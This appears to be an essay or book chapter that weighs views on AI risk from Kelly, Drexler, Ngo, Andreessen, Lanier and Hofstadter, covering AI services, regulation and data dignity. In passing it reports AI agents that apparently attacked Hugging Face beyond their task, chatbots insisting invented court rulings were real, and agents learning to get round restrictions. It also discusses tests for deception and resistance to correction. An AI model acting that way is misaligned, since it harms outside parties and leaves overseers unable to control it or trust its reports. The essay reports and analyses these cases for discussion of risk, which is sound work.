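The start-up forecast was right but easy to meet, since Kelly didn't say how many of the 10,000 would succeed. *The Inevitable* contains a bolder forecast, that a child born in 2016 will rarely need to see a doctor for a diagnosis by adulthood. Nobody can check that one until about 2034.

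Companies usually charge for language models by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. The price of a token at any given level of quality has fallen steeply, but customers now give the models much longer jobs, so their bills may not fall. If the price falls to a tenth, and a job with many steps uses a hundred times as many tokens as a single answer, the job costs ten times what the answer used to cost. The job may still cost much less than a person's wages, and that comparison matters more for employment.

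Kelly was roughly right that there would be few leading suppliers, but his explanation was less accurate. Google had far more users and data than OpenAI in 2022, yet OpenAI released ChatGPT. Language models had learned mostly from text that any large company could collect. The cost of chips and data centres has been a more serious barrier. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Almost everything is in the cloud* (2022) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled about two-thirds of cloud infrastructure. An AI company that rents its computers may therefore depend on a competitor. The largest data centres also draw as much electricity as a city, so the costs of the business resemble those of power generation more closely than Kelly's loop of users and data would suggest.

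### One model for many uses

The 99 per cent forecast matters most for risk. Nobody has counted people's encounters with AI, but in 2024 a typical person with a phone encountered dozens of narrow systems a day, such as spam filters, maps, fraud checks and film recommendations. Kelly included AI that people interact with "directly or indirectly", so he may have been close if we simply count encounters. But he didn't foresee that a single program would translate a letter, explain a contract, write software and suggest a recipe.

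In his 2014 article, Kelly forecast both narrow specialists and "general-purpose" suppliers. The two are compatible if a supplier is like a power station and the specialists are like appliances that run on its electricity. As it turned out, companies made the product itself general by training one large model on text about almost everything. Customers adapted the model to a job by describing the job in ordinary language or by training the model a little further.

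This made economic sense because one expensive round of training could serve many jobs. Suppose a specialist costs $10 million to train. A general model costs $1 billion, plus $100,000 to adapt it to each job. For *n* jobs, the costs in millions of dollars are

specialists: 10*n*  general model: 1,000 + 0.1*n*.

In this invented example, the specialists cost $100 million for ten jobs and the general model costs just over $1 billion. The general model becomes cheaper at 102 jobs, and for a thousand jobs it costs $1.1 billion, compared with $10 billion for the specialists. These figures leave out the cost of running the models. A large model uses more computing power for every answer, so companies still make small, specialised models of the kind Kelly described for simple tasks that they repeat millions of times. Many of these are now derived from a general model.

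General models also weaken Kelly's theory of jobs. In his fourth stage, people had time to move on to new work because somebody had to train each robot for each new task. That delay is much shorter if a general model can already do half of a new occupation when it appears. Some delay remains, because even the best models still fail most of the long professional tasks in GDPx. But Kelly's theory depends on machines being slow to switch jobs, and their ability to switch has improved more than any other since he wrote.

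Kelly also expected people to work as partners with machines, and predicted that their pay would depend on how well they did so. In the TED talk he said that the best chess player in the world was a team of people and AI, rather than either alone. He had some evidence for this, since Intagrand, a team of people and programs, had won a 2014 tournament open to such teams. Programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. Kelly's other point about chess has held up better. By 2014 there were more than twice as many grandmasters as in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, and the best of them had trained with programs. But chess may be a poor guide to other work, because people pay to watch other people play it, while someone who needs a document translated may not care who translates it.

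Kelly still expects robots to be specialists. On his blog, *Making the Inevitable Obvious*, he discusses a bet about whether robots will beat the best professional basketball players by 2040, and he considers a robot win nearly impossible. He thinks any robot that succeeds at basketball will be designed for it and won't be able to win at volleyball. His case may be stronger here, because a body that suits one job often gets in the way of another, and nobody can change a body by typing new instructions.

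### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist, took superintelligence seriously and still reached a picture much like Kelly's. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed a model he called comprehensive AI services, in which many services together can do almost any task at a superhuman level, including developing new services. No single machine has to be able to do everything or have goals beyond its task.

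Drexler accepted that such a system could lead to an intelligence explosion, because if AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can gradually automate AI research too, and each advance will speed up the next. He thought the improvement would come from the whole process of research and development, in which stable systems build other stable systems, rather than from a machine that designs its own successor, as I. J. Good had imagined. He argued that an agent that rewrites itself would be harder to build than these services and would offer customers nothing they couldn't already buy.

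Drexler's main example is translation. A translation service could know more psychology, history and geophysics than any person, and use all of it to turn one text into another. Each job ends when the translation is finished. The service has no goal for the state of the world next year, so it has no reason to acquire resources or protect itself. Drexler based this on the orthogonality thesis, which allows a highly intelligent system to have a small goal that ends at a fixed time. Others had used the same thesis to argue that AI is dangerous.

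Kelly expected machines to be harmless partly because they would be narrow, and general models have removed much of that reassurance. Drexler's account repairs this weakness in Kelly's case. In it, a service can have knowledge of every subject and still be safe, provided that its task is limited.

Drexler warned that AI services could still empower bad actors, support addictive products and help someone build a dangerous agent. He also wanted more research on when a collection of services might start to behave like an agent. A criminal could buy a plan from one service and the code to carry it out from another, even if neither service had a harmful goal. Suppliers could watch for such customers and cut them off, which is easier if there are only a few suppliers. They can't do this to someone who runs a downloaded model on his own computers, much as a power company can't cut off a customer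 with his own generator.

In *Import AI 441*, Jack Clark (2026) credits Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter powerful AI as a set of services rather than as an inscrutable independent agent. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells such services. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his work, notes that he says little about two important matters: when people would want agents anyway, and the trend towards models so large that only a few companies can compete.

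The second omission also affects safety. Drexler hoped that services from different sources could check one another's work, but if the services are all versions of the same general model, they may well miss the same flaws.

### Pressure to remove the people

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, discussed the model with Drexler several times before publishing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He agreed that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman machine. His main objection was that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

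Ngo doubted that people could divide complex work into separate tasks. While writing his comments, he had to keep his overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it constantly and draw on much of what he knew. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He also noted that networks that learn a whole task were already outperforming systems that people had divided into parts. And if many services needed the same abilities, it would be more efficient to build them once, in a single system. The rise of general models largely supports him on this point.

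The evidence supports Kelly less on goals. A company can train a model on nearly everything and still sell it in short sessions that end when the customer has an answer, as Drexler's translation service does. But companies have also begun to sell agents that work for hours and choose their own intermediate steps, because customers want long jobs done with less supervision. An agent can be a commercial product and still cause harm that nobody asked for, as OpenAI's own agents probably did at Hugging Face.

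Ngo expected competition to push people out of the system. If a chief executive can't improve on the strategy one AI recommends, or on the way another carries it out, the company has no reason to keep paying the executive. It might then combine its AI services into one system and give that system an open-ended goal, such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other accounts of how AI might cause a catastrophe. Companies could reach this point by buying a little more judgement each year from the kind of utility Kelly described.

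## Marc Andreessen's case against AI risk, 2023

Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, thinks competition will keep the technology beneficial and that regulators are the greater danger. Drexler and Ngo, by contrast, worried about what companies might do once competition had pushed people out of important company decisions.

As a student at the University of Illinois, Andreessen led the team that wrote Mosaic, the first easy-to-use graphical web browser that ran on many kinds of computers. After graduating in 1993, he co-founded Netscape, which Wladawsky-Berger recounts helped turn the web into a business. Wired ran a feature on Mosaic in October 1994, and Time put Andreessen on its cover in February 1996, barefoot on a gilded throne. He later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z.

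In late May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A week later Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, argued that such fears were a moral panic. He said on a podcast that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, according to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*.

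"Why AI Will Save the World" considers five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. Andreessen rejects the first four and accepts the fifth. He thinks the greatest danger is that China will dominate AI.

### No wants, so no danger

Andreessen calls the fear of extinction a category error, a mistake about what kind of thing AI is. He argues that animals have evolved over billions of years to fight for survival, while AI is code that people build, own and control. He writes that "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals, it doesn't want to kill you", and that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Steven Pinker had made a more careful version of this argument on Edge.

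*Eliciting responses to Marc Andreessen's Why AI Will Save the World*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the essay's mistake was to infer "no risk" from "no intention". A heat-seeking missile isn't alive and wants nothing, but it turns when its target turns, and the pilot has to treat it as if it were trying to hit him. The risk argument requires only a machine that chooses actions for their expected effect on some outcome and switches to other actions when people get in the way. Neither Bostrom's machine that calculates digits of pi nor Stuart Russell's machine with a badly chosen objective needs feelings about people to be dangerous.

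This reply shows that a machine without desires could be dangerous, but not that current systems have goals of the relevant kind. One reader of a rebuttal to Andreessen argued that they do, because developers train language models to minimise a "loss function", a measure of the model's errors, and other goals could emerge from that one. But training a network to minimise loss does not establish that it has goals. It may end up pursuing something other than low loss, or nothing at all, just as natural selection favours animals that leave descendants, though few animals think about descendants.

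A commenter on *The Dial of Progress*, an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, argued instead that learning instrumental goals did almost nothing for the abilities of current systems, so instrumental convergence was a false premise. This claim was easier to defend in 2023, before companies sold agents that choose their own intermediate steps. An agent that looks for a password because its job requires one is pursuing an instrumental goal. But it may well stop there, and nobody has shown that all such agents would go on to seek power.

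Another reader defended Andreessen by saying that regulating AI because of an imagined superhuman program was like regulating the laser industry in case somebody built a laser that could eat through the Earth's core. This is a better argument than the toaster comparison because it addresses whether anyone can build the dangerous machine. But Andreessen can't use it, because he accepts most of the risk argument's claims about capability. He writes that AI will probably be "the control layer for everything in the world", and he welcomes the prospect of machines that replace all existing human labour. He therefore has to rely on the claims that the machines have no desires and that their owners will control them.

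### Who controls the machine

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had interviewed Andreessen earlier that year, disputed the claim about control. Futurist Gerd, the speaker Gerd Leonhard's website, quotes Patel's central objection: "The claim that you will completely control any system you build is obviously false". Patel pointed out that the scientists who built the Chernobyl power plant didn't want it to melt down. A reader blamed the plant's operators, but this supports Patel, since people had built, owned and operated the reactor and still lost control of it. Andreessen blocked Patel on Twitter, according to the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* page on Kris Yotam's wiki.

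Chernobyl is evidence about accidents, not about machines that resist their owners, because a reactor can't plan. The OpenAI agents that probably attacked Hugging Face are a closer example. The attack shows that someone can own an AI system without controlling it, though not that AI will try to kill anyone.

Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar, made a similar point in his margin notes on Andreessen's essay. Chatbots had invented court decisions and insisted they were real, though nobody had designed them to. Jacobs also noticed that Andreessen begins by promising every child a tutor with infinite patience and compassion, and a few pages later describes the same technology as mere code that wants nothing. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he objects that Andreessen promised to consider the arguments on their merits and then called people names.

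Andreessen's own firm, a16z, later published a very different view in *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares* (2025). Shear, who founded the alignment company Softmax and had briefly run OpenAI, argued that treating human-level AI as a tool could be catastrophic. He wants machines that care about people and can refuse harmful requests. He wasn't answering Andreessen, but his argument exposes a conflict between two parts of the essay. If AI always does what its owner wants, it is less likely to rebel, but it is also more useful to the criminals and terrorists whom Andreessen does fear. Shear's solution also has a drawback, because a machine that can refuse harmful requests might refuse good ones too.

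### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen borrows an idea from economics to explain who wants AI regulation. Baptists supported Prohibition in the United States because they thought drinking was destroying society, while bootleggers profited from it by selling alcohol illegally. He argues that the Baptists of AI sincerely believe in the danger, and that the bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that new companies and open-source projects can't afford to follow.

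Andreessen says the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Congress passed it after the financial crisis, partly to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and he says the big banks turned it to their own advantage. Those banks are now much larger. That doesn't prove the law caused their growth, but a rule with a fixed cost does favor large companies. If following a safety rule costs $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million spends all of its revenue. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by applying the rule only to the largest developers.

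Andreessen allows that the "Baptists", his term for sincere believers in AI risk, may be right and still give cover to people who profit from their cause. Regulatory capture is therefore a reason to write rules carefully, whether or not the danger is real. But he also dismisses the danger by questioning the motives of people who warn about it. He says some inventors of AI exaggerate its power to seem important, that safety researchers "are paid to be doomers", and that the movement has become an apocalypse cult.

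His critics questioned his motives in return. Disconnect, a technology newsletter, noted that his firm had been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency before it took up AI. Jabberwocking's *Progress is good* quotes the political scientist Henry Farrell, who called Andreessen's next manifesto a creed for "the Religion of Progress" and counted 113 uses of "we believe". By his own test, Andreessen looks like a bootlegger, since he profits when AI companies grow without restrictions. But Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a rejoinder from another venture capital firm, criticized him for psychoanalysing worried people instead of addressing the issue. Its writer admired Andreessen and also invested in technology, so a financial interest doesn't dictate an investor's conclusions.

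An expert's motives matter when people have to take the expert's word, but much less when the expert gives an argument that anyone can check. In his best story about motives, Andreessen repeats John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer's guilt over the atomic bomb, that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. Von Neumann may have been right about Oppenheimer, but that didn't make the bomb any less dangerous.

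### What would count as evidence

Andreessen asks, "What is the testable hypothesis?" He wants to know what would falsify the claim that AI threatens humanity, and how people would know they were entering a danger zone. These are fair questions, especially since Bostrom argued that a dangerous machine might behave well until it was too late to stop it.

Three founders of the start-up Mechanize repeated the charge of unfalsifiability in the title of their own defence, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They complained that the safety community has no standard argument and no single text for critics to answer. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that they were insisting on empirical evidence and refusing to consider any other kind of argument.

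Nobody can test in advance whether AI will cause human extinction, but researchers can test some of the steps that might lead to it. They can check whether agents deceive their developers, interfere with attempts to correct them, or break into computers that nobody told them to enter. If agents did these things less often as they became more capable, even when they had opportunities and believed nobody was watching, the risk argument would be much weaker. The Hugging Face attack, however, is evidence for the argument. Andreessen's claim that AI will not destroy the world is no easier to falsify in advance.

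### Delay as a form of murder

In October 2023, Andreessen made a broader case for technology in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). His June essay had treated the fear of AI as a mistake, but he now listed "existential risk", "risk management" and the "Precautionary Principle" among the names for what he described as a six-decade campaign "against technology and against life". The precautionary principle is roughly the idea that people should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it. Andreessen says it would have prevented nearly all progress since people first harnessed fire.

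Andreessen argues that slowing AI down will lead to deaths it could have prevented, from disease, car crashes and friendly fire in war, and he calls those deaths "a form of murder". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argues that he would have made a powerful argument about the risks of slowing innovation if he had stopped there instead of adding a list of enemies.

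The argument deserves an answer because delay can kill people. About 60 million people die every year. Suppose a one-year delay leads to 10 million deaths that AI would have prevented. With eight billion people alive, the delay still saves more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 800. If it lowers the chance by only one in 10,000, it saves an expected 800,000 lives and loses 10 million, and Andreessen is right to oppose it. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk, which he never estimates. A delay that postpones the danger without making the machines safer saves nobody in the long run.

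Andreessen uses nuclear power as his example of the harm precaution can do. He says its opponents invented the precautionary principle to stop it, and he calls this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. Historians usually trace the principle to West German clean-air policy in the early 1970s. Brown and Duguid had blamed nuclear power's troubles on more than public fear. Caution about reactors may still have led to many deaths from coal pollution. But people can improve the next reactor after even a terrible accident, and they may not get that chance after a machine escapes human control.

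Andreessen also expects markets to discipline companies, because a seller whose customers stay away has to change or leave the market. This works when customers can see the harm, survive it and buy from someone else, but less well when the harm falls on people who weren't customers.

### Old arguments and new ones

Andreessen names George Gilder, Kevin Kelly, Stewart Brand and Louis Rossetto among the manifesto's "patron saints". Much of his case resembles an earlier one. In 2001, Gilder and Richard Vigilante had replied to Bill Joy that computers don't evolve, that banning dangerous knowledge would take a surveillance state, and that open development was safer. Andreessen says AI has no evolved drives, imagines "jackbooted thugs in black helicopters" seizing computer chips, and wants no regulatory barriers to open-source AI. He proposes using AI for defence, for instance by attaching cryptographic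 signatures to genuine videos so people can recognise fakes.

But Andreessen no longer doubts that the machines will be intelligent. Gilder and Vigilante had used the absence of evolution to argue that computers couldn't improve by themselves, whereas Andreessen uses it only to argue that they won't want anything. The manifesto predicts an "intelligence takeoff" and calls AI a "universal problem solver". This contradicts Kelly, one of the manifesto's own "patron saints", who had argued that no mind is universal and that intelligence alone doesn't produce progress. It also gives Gebru and Torres some support, because Andreessen's optimism does depend on something close to superintelligence, even if Kelly's doesn't.

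Andreessen also has a new answer to Hans Moravec's prediction that robotic industries would price people out of a living. He says comparative advantage guarantees high employment however good machines become. Under this principle, someone who is best at everything still gains by buying most things from others, because nobody can do everything at once. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage. If a machine does an hour of human work in a minute, and a minute of machine time costs one cent, no employer who can rent enough machines will pay a person more than a cent for that hour of work.

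Andreessen's other main addition is China. He says the Chinese government wants AI for authoritarian control, and that the United States should race to "absolute global dominance". But he also says AI is only mathematics and code and will spread like air, which makes lasting dominance hard to imagine, particularly if open-source developers give their work to everyone. Patel thought that if China won the race, much of the harm would come from its probably neglecting alignment. A reader replied that the Chinese government has every reason to make machines obey it. Both may be partly right, since an obedient machine could serve an oppressive government well.

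### Money and the calls to slow down

Andreessen moved from supporting Democrats to supporting Donald Trump's 2024 campaign. Kris Yotam's wiki cites Joe Biden's proposed minimum tax on billionaires as one reason. In August 2025 his firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans. The alliance fits the bootlegger theory poorly. Andreessen had expected leading AI companies to want regulation, but the president of one was helping to pay for the campaign against it.

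In September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to coordinate the pace of their progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that they needed to. On Andreessen's theory, this could be the start of a cartel. The suspicion is reasonable, since an agreement among the leading companies might also protect them from new rivals. But it doesn't explain why Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, quit that month before his equity had vested and warned that AI could kill everyone.

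Five months earlier, Andreessen had made a milder objection to predictions of rapid change. According to a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he argued that both utopians and doomers are wrong about how fast things will change because of the messy reality of eight billion people. This view is much less dramatic than an intelligence takeoff and close to Rodney Brooks's view of deployment. Like Brooks's, it applies more to jobs than to loss of control.

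## What Kelly, Lanier and others said after ChatGPT

Marc Andreessen named Kevin Kelly among the patron saints of techno-optimism, but Kelly's writing about AI since 2022 is much calmer than Andreessen's manifesto. He began with an essay on image generators, which Wired put online in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and printed as *Engines of Wow* (2023). Kelly wrote that people had heard all their lives that computers could never be truly creative, yet were now using just four services to make more than 20 million images a day. He treated the reassurance about creativity as mistaken, but described the images as something that people and machines "cocreate".

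### Kelly's five points, revisited

Kelly wrote a short memo for Wired's Middle East edition in November 2024. In August 2025 he reposted it on his blog, The Technium, as *Artificial Intelligences, So Far*, because he thought it still held up. In it he repeats much of "The Myth of a Superhuman AI", including the point that intelligence is "not a ladder". He expects hundreds of kinds of AI instead of one that runs the world. He also accuses "doomers" of hyping AI more than anyone else by promoting "the most extreme fantasy version" of it.

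Kelly's main message was that people have time. He thought organisations would need five to ten years to absorb the AI they already had, even if nobody improved it. He again found exponential growth only in the data and computing power that went into AI. He could find only several hundred people worldwide who had lost their jobs to AI, most of them translators.

The point about adoption is the strongest of these. Kelly wrote the memo before METR published its measure of time horizons, and reposted it afterwards without mentioning the measure. His count of lost jobs probably leaves out a lot of lost work, because many translators are freelancers, who can lose most of their work without being laid off. He also wrote that the researchers who built language models wanted translation software and were "completely surprised" when bits of reasoning emerged. He expected more such surprises, so the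 slow progress he saw up to 2024 is a weak guide to what comes next.

By late 2026 Kelly expected AI to take many more jobs. In *A Proposal for Universal National Service*, published on The Technium, he favoured outdoor work, health care and data collection for young conscripts, partly because he thought AI would probably replace some of those jobs last.

Kelly's view of what the machines can do had changed more. *Three Modes of Cognition* (2026), published on his blog The Technium, divides human-like intelligence into reasoning from knowledge, a sense of how the physical world behaves, and continuous learning. Kelly wrote that language models' reasoning from knowledge already "greatly exceeds the capabilities of humans". Machines also had some sense of the physical world, as driverless cars show, but they couldn't learn continuously. An employee who makes a mistake can avoid it the next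 day, while a language model stays much the same until its developer retrains it. Kelly thought the lack of continuous learning was a major reason AI agents hadn't replaced workers, and that the next sudden jump in capabilities would probably come when someone solved that problem.

This is a weaker reassurance than the one he gave in 2017. If "smarter than humans" means nothing, no invention can make it true, whereas somebody might add a missing ability next year. A machine that can't learn from its mistakes can also do harm the first time it makes one. The OpenAI agents that probably attacked Hugging Face didn't need to remember the attack. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophy paper, supports Kelly's view that minds don't fall on a single scale, but argues that a system can make bizarre errors and still have general intelligence.

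Kelly has become less sure of his own theory. For *The Periodic Table of Cognition*, published on The Technium in 2025, he had ChatGPT draft a chart of the elements of intelligence, and it suggested 49. He compared himself and today's AI researchers to the pioneers of electricity, who discovered what it could do while holding mistaken theories about what it was. He expected everyone's theory of intelligence, including his own, to prove "profoundly wrong". In August 2026 he wrote on The Technium that nobody knows whether intelligence has one dimension or many.

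| His claim in 2017 | What he has written since 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless | Models already far exceed people in one kind of reasoning, and nobody knows how many dimensions there are | Softened |
| No mind is general-purpose | Most AIs will do niche tasks, but some will be general-purpose | Slightly softened |
| Only something like human tissue could think very much like a human at a useful speed | No AI will think like a human, but three kinds of cognition could together make "something like a human intelligence" | Softened |
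| Intelligence has a limit, perhaps close to the human level | A theory of intelligence might show where the limit is | Held, without the guess about humans |
| Intelligence is only one factor in progress | Adoption is slow, but simulations inside AI models could replace some early experiments | Mostly held |

The first change matters most, because someone who doesn't know whether intelligence has one dimension can't know that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Kelly hasn't said that he has abandoned the claim, but he no longer writes as if human-level AI were absurd. In July 2026 he recommended a profile of Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose forecasts had alarmed Bill Joy, and praised Moravec's "correct prediction", made decades earlier, that artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2028. The remark survives on RSS Parrot's *The Technium*, an automated feed of his blog. It is only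 one line in a list of links, and Kelly called the prediction correct two years before anyone could confirm it.

His views on alignment have also moved closer to those of safety researchers such as Stuart Russell. In 2014 he thought that if an AI made a bad decision, people would simply correct its algorithm. In the August essay he wrote that engineers were trying to align machines by "unscientific trial and error", and that they might need a theory of intelligence before they could give a machine values and not just rules.

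### A swarm that nobody runs

Kelly still rejects the idea of one dominant machine. The future he considers more likely resembles the world of *Out of Control*, with better machines. In October 2026 he wrote on The Technium that instead of "one huge AI in the sky", he thought vast numbers of small AIs would be working in the background of everyday life in fifty years, like the species on a coral reef. Some would be about as clever as an insect and others would be mathematical geniuses, and they would check and repair one another and pass work between them.

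He doesn't expect this to be safe. Such a system seizes up if its parts are too closely connected and falls apart if they are too loosely connected, so he considers sudden collapse a prime danger. He also expects scams, parasites and hostile hacking agents. People would need something like an immune system to find and isolate them, along with layers of permissions and fences. He thinks managing this will resemble gardening more than engineering, with people steering it "indirectly, imperfectly", as they steer a city.

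This gives up much of the safety Kelly promised in 2014. He now says no company or government will be able to control the swarm, and that when it makes a mistake there will probably be no single owner to blame. He also expects it to think in ways that none of its parts do, in which case people may have no single algorithm to correct. One AI is less likely to seize power when others could resist it, but people could still lose control of the whole system. Kelly also expects swarms to do the work of corporations and act like them, which is close to Richard Ngo's worry that competition will push people out of important decisions.

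In 2014 Kelly predicted that two or three companies would sell most of the world's AI, but he now thinks AI is probably as centralised as it will ever be, and that people will own and train their own. He said that training a new model costs half a billion dollars, and that the cost of a given level of capability halves every six or seven months. If it keeps halving every seven months for another decade, matching today's model will cost about $3,500, so his forecast follows from his figures as long as the trend lasts.

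Kelly would much rather have a billion AIs running the world than three or four, partly because people could use their own AIs without anyone's permission. Terrorists could do the same, which was Joy's fear in 2000. Kelly says only that personal AIs will create some new problems.

In July 2026 Kelly wrote that AI would "generate the greatest problems we have ever had". He hopes for what he calls protopia, a world that gets one or two per cent better each year as it solves old problems and creates new ones. At 1 per cent a year, the world would be about 2.7 times better after a century. He added that this works only if no catastrophe interrupts it, and gave an asteroid strike and a nuclear world war as examples. He and the safety researchers still disagree mainly about whether AI could cause such an interruption.

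### Lanier: there is no AI

Lanier denied that the new chatbots were artificial intelligence. In *There Is No A.I.*, published in the New Yorker in April 2023, he argued that people can control the technology if they stop mythologising it. His view had changed little since he called AI a belief system in 2000 and a myth in 2014. He described GPT-4 as something like a version of Wikipedia with much more data, "mashed together using statistics", as quoted in *Hidden*, a post on the novelist Arnon Grunberg's website. According to the trade publication NAB Amplify, he would rather people called such programs "an innovative form of social collaboration".

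The title sounds like a dismissal of the danger, and in 2023 an UnHerd interviewer asked Lanier whether he thought the recent developments weren't a problem. He replied that he had publicly said people could use the new technologies, as well as older ones, to destroy themselves. In 2000 he had regarded bad software as humanity's best protection against extinction, so by 2023 he had become more worried.

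Lanier thinks confusion about AI makes the danger worse. In USC Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down*, he wrote that AI could do great harm through campaigns of fake videos that undermine society, but only if people insist on mystifying it so much that they can't work with it responsibly. His advice not to mystify AI is good, since a voter who knows how a fake video is made will probably examine it more carefully. But "only if" is too strong, because a fraudster who has no illusions about AI can still use it to empty a bank account.

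Lanier's description of AI as a collaboration among people also fits some systems poorly. Language models depend on human writing, but DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. And if Lanier counts whatever a machine produces as recombined human work, no achievement by a machine could change his mind.

### How data dignity would work

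Lanier's remedy is "data dignity", which he had outlined when describing the unpaid translators. When someone asks a model for a picture, the system would work out whose work most influenced the result and credit those who want credit. In some versions it would also pay them, and the companies in the middle would earn fees, according to the passages collected in *Jaron Lanier--There is no AI*. In UCTV's recorded talk *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023), he proposed explaining what models do through the relative influence of particular inputs, using a "provenance calculation mechanism".

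The obvious way to calculate influence is to remove a source, train the model again, and see how much the answer changes. If *v*(*S*) is the probability that a model trained on the collection *S* gives a particular answer, the influence of source *i* is

*v*(everything) − *v*(everything except *i*).

Suppose ten websites carry the same recipe and nobody else does. Removing any one of them makes no difference, so all ten score zero, even though the model wouldn't know the recipe if all ten were removed. Economists have a fairer method, the Shapley value, which adds the sources one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each improves the result. Each of the ten sites then gets a tenth of the credit. But this method requires training a separate model on every possible combination of sources. Twenty sources have more than a million combinations, and a language model learns from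 billions of pages.

Researchers therefore use approximations. One of them, the influence function, uses a trained model to estimate how its answer would change if one training example had counted slightly more or less. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic applied this method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The method can identify passages that probably shaped a particular answer, but tracing every reply would take far more computing. The estimates are also hard to check, because the only direct test is to train the model again. A chatbot that looks up a web page before answering can easily credit that page, but that credit leaves out everything the chatbot learned in training.

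In September 2026, Kelly argued on The Technium that companies should be allowed to train models on copyrighted work without paying. He wrote that removing an average source would make virtually no difference because nearly everything in it appears elsewhere, and that no one can practically measure a source's influence among trillions of parameters.

The ten websites show the flaw in the first of these arguments. Removing one translator makes no difference to a translation service, but removing all of them would leave it with nothing to learn from. Kelly's point about measurement is better. He notes that there are more hours of *Star Wars* reviews than of *Star Wars* films, so a model may know the films mainly through the reviewers. If payments accurately reflected influence, the critics might then earn more than the film-makers. A month later, Kelly himself wanted metrics that could trace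 influence through his swarm of AIs and estimate what would have happened without a given component. That may well be easier than tracing the influence of training data, since engineers can record the messages between AIs and rerun the system with one AI removed.

Even if each person's contribution could be calculated perfectly, many people might not receive much. Suppose an AI company takes in $10 billion a year and sets aside a tenth of it for 100 million contributors. If they share it equally, each gets $10. If half the money goes to the 10,000 most influential people, they get $50,000 each and everyone else gets about $5. Data dignity could support some specialists whose new work the models need, but it wouldn't replace most lost wages.

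Lanier also thinks it would make AI safer. TechCentral.ie reports his argument that problems of security, quality and false answers become manageable once people open the black box and deal with the human data inside. This is plausible when the data causes the problem. If someone has planted false medical advice on the web, tracing a bad answer to that page would help engineers remove it. But developers now also train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, and if an agent learns to get round a restriction this way, there may be no author to trace.

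### The sceptic who changed his mind

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, shifted his position much further. He had long believed that the human mind was so intricate that machines wouldn't approach it for a very long time, and he had energetically criticised GPT-2 and GPT-3. While GPT-3 was still among the best models, he wrote in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* that the achievements of neural networks were astonishing but that the networks were not conscious.

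In an interview posted in June 2023, Douglas Hofstadter said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He now thought the mind was less "impenetrably complex" than he had imagined when he wrote his books. According to *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said the accelerating progress had caught him off guard, and compared his terror to seeing an oncoming tsunami. He thought it conceivable that AI would destroy humanity, and that even if it didn't, it might make people almost insignificant by comparison.

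Hofstadter's change was less sudden than it looked, because he had told a room of Google engineers years earlier that he was terrified. A few days after the interview appeared, he still called GPT-4's attempt to explain, in his voice, why he had written *Gödel, Escher, Bach* "a travesty", as reported in The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023). He thought the idea that machines could validly replace human authors was an illusion, and feared that their confident errors would undermine truth. This criticism is compatible with his fear, because he was judging what GPT-4 could do then, and was frightened by how quickly the models were improving.

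Gwern Branwen, a writer who takes the risk from AI seriously, drew attention to the interview in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*. He observed that people had widely shared Hofstadter's criticisms of deep learning and had apparently trusted him as an authority while he was negative about it. Hofstadter's new opinion at first went largely unnoticed. This is a fair complaint about how people choose their experts, but it doesn't show that Hofstadter's new view is right, since neither his earlier confidence nor his later fear is proof.

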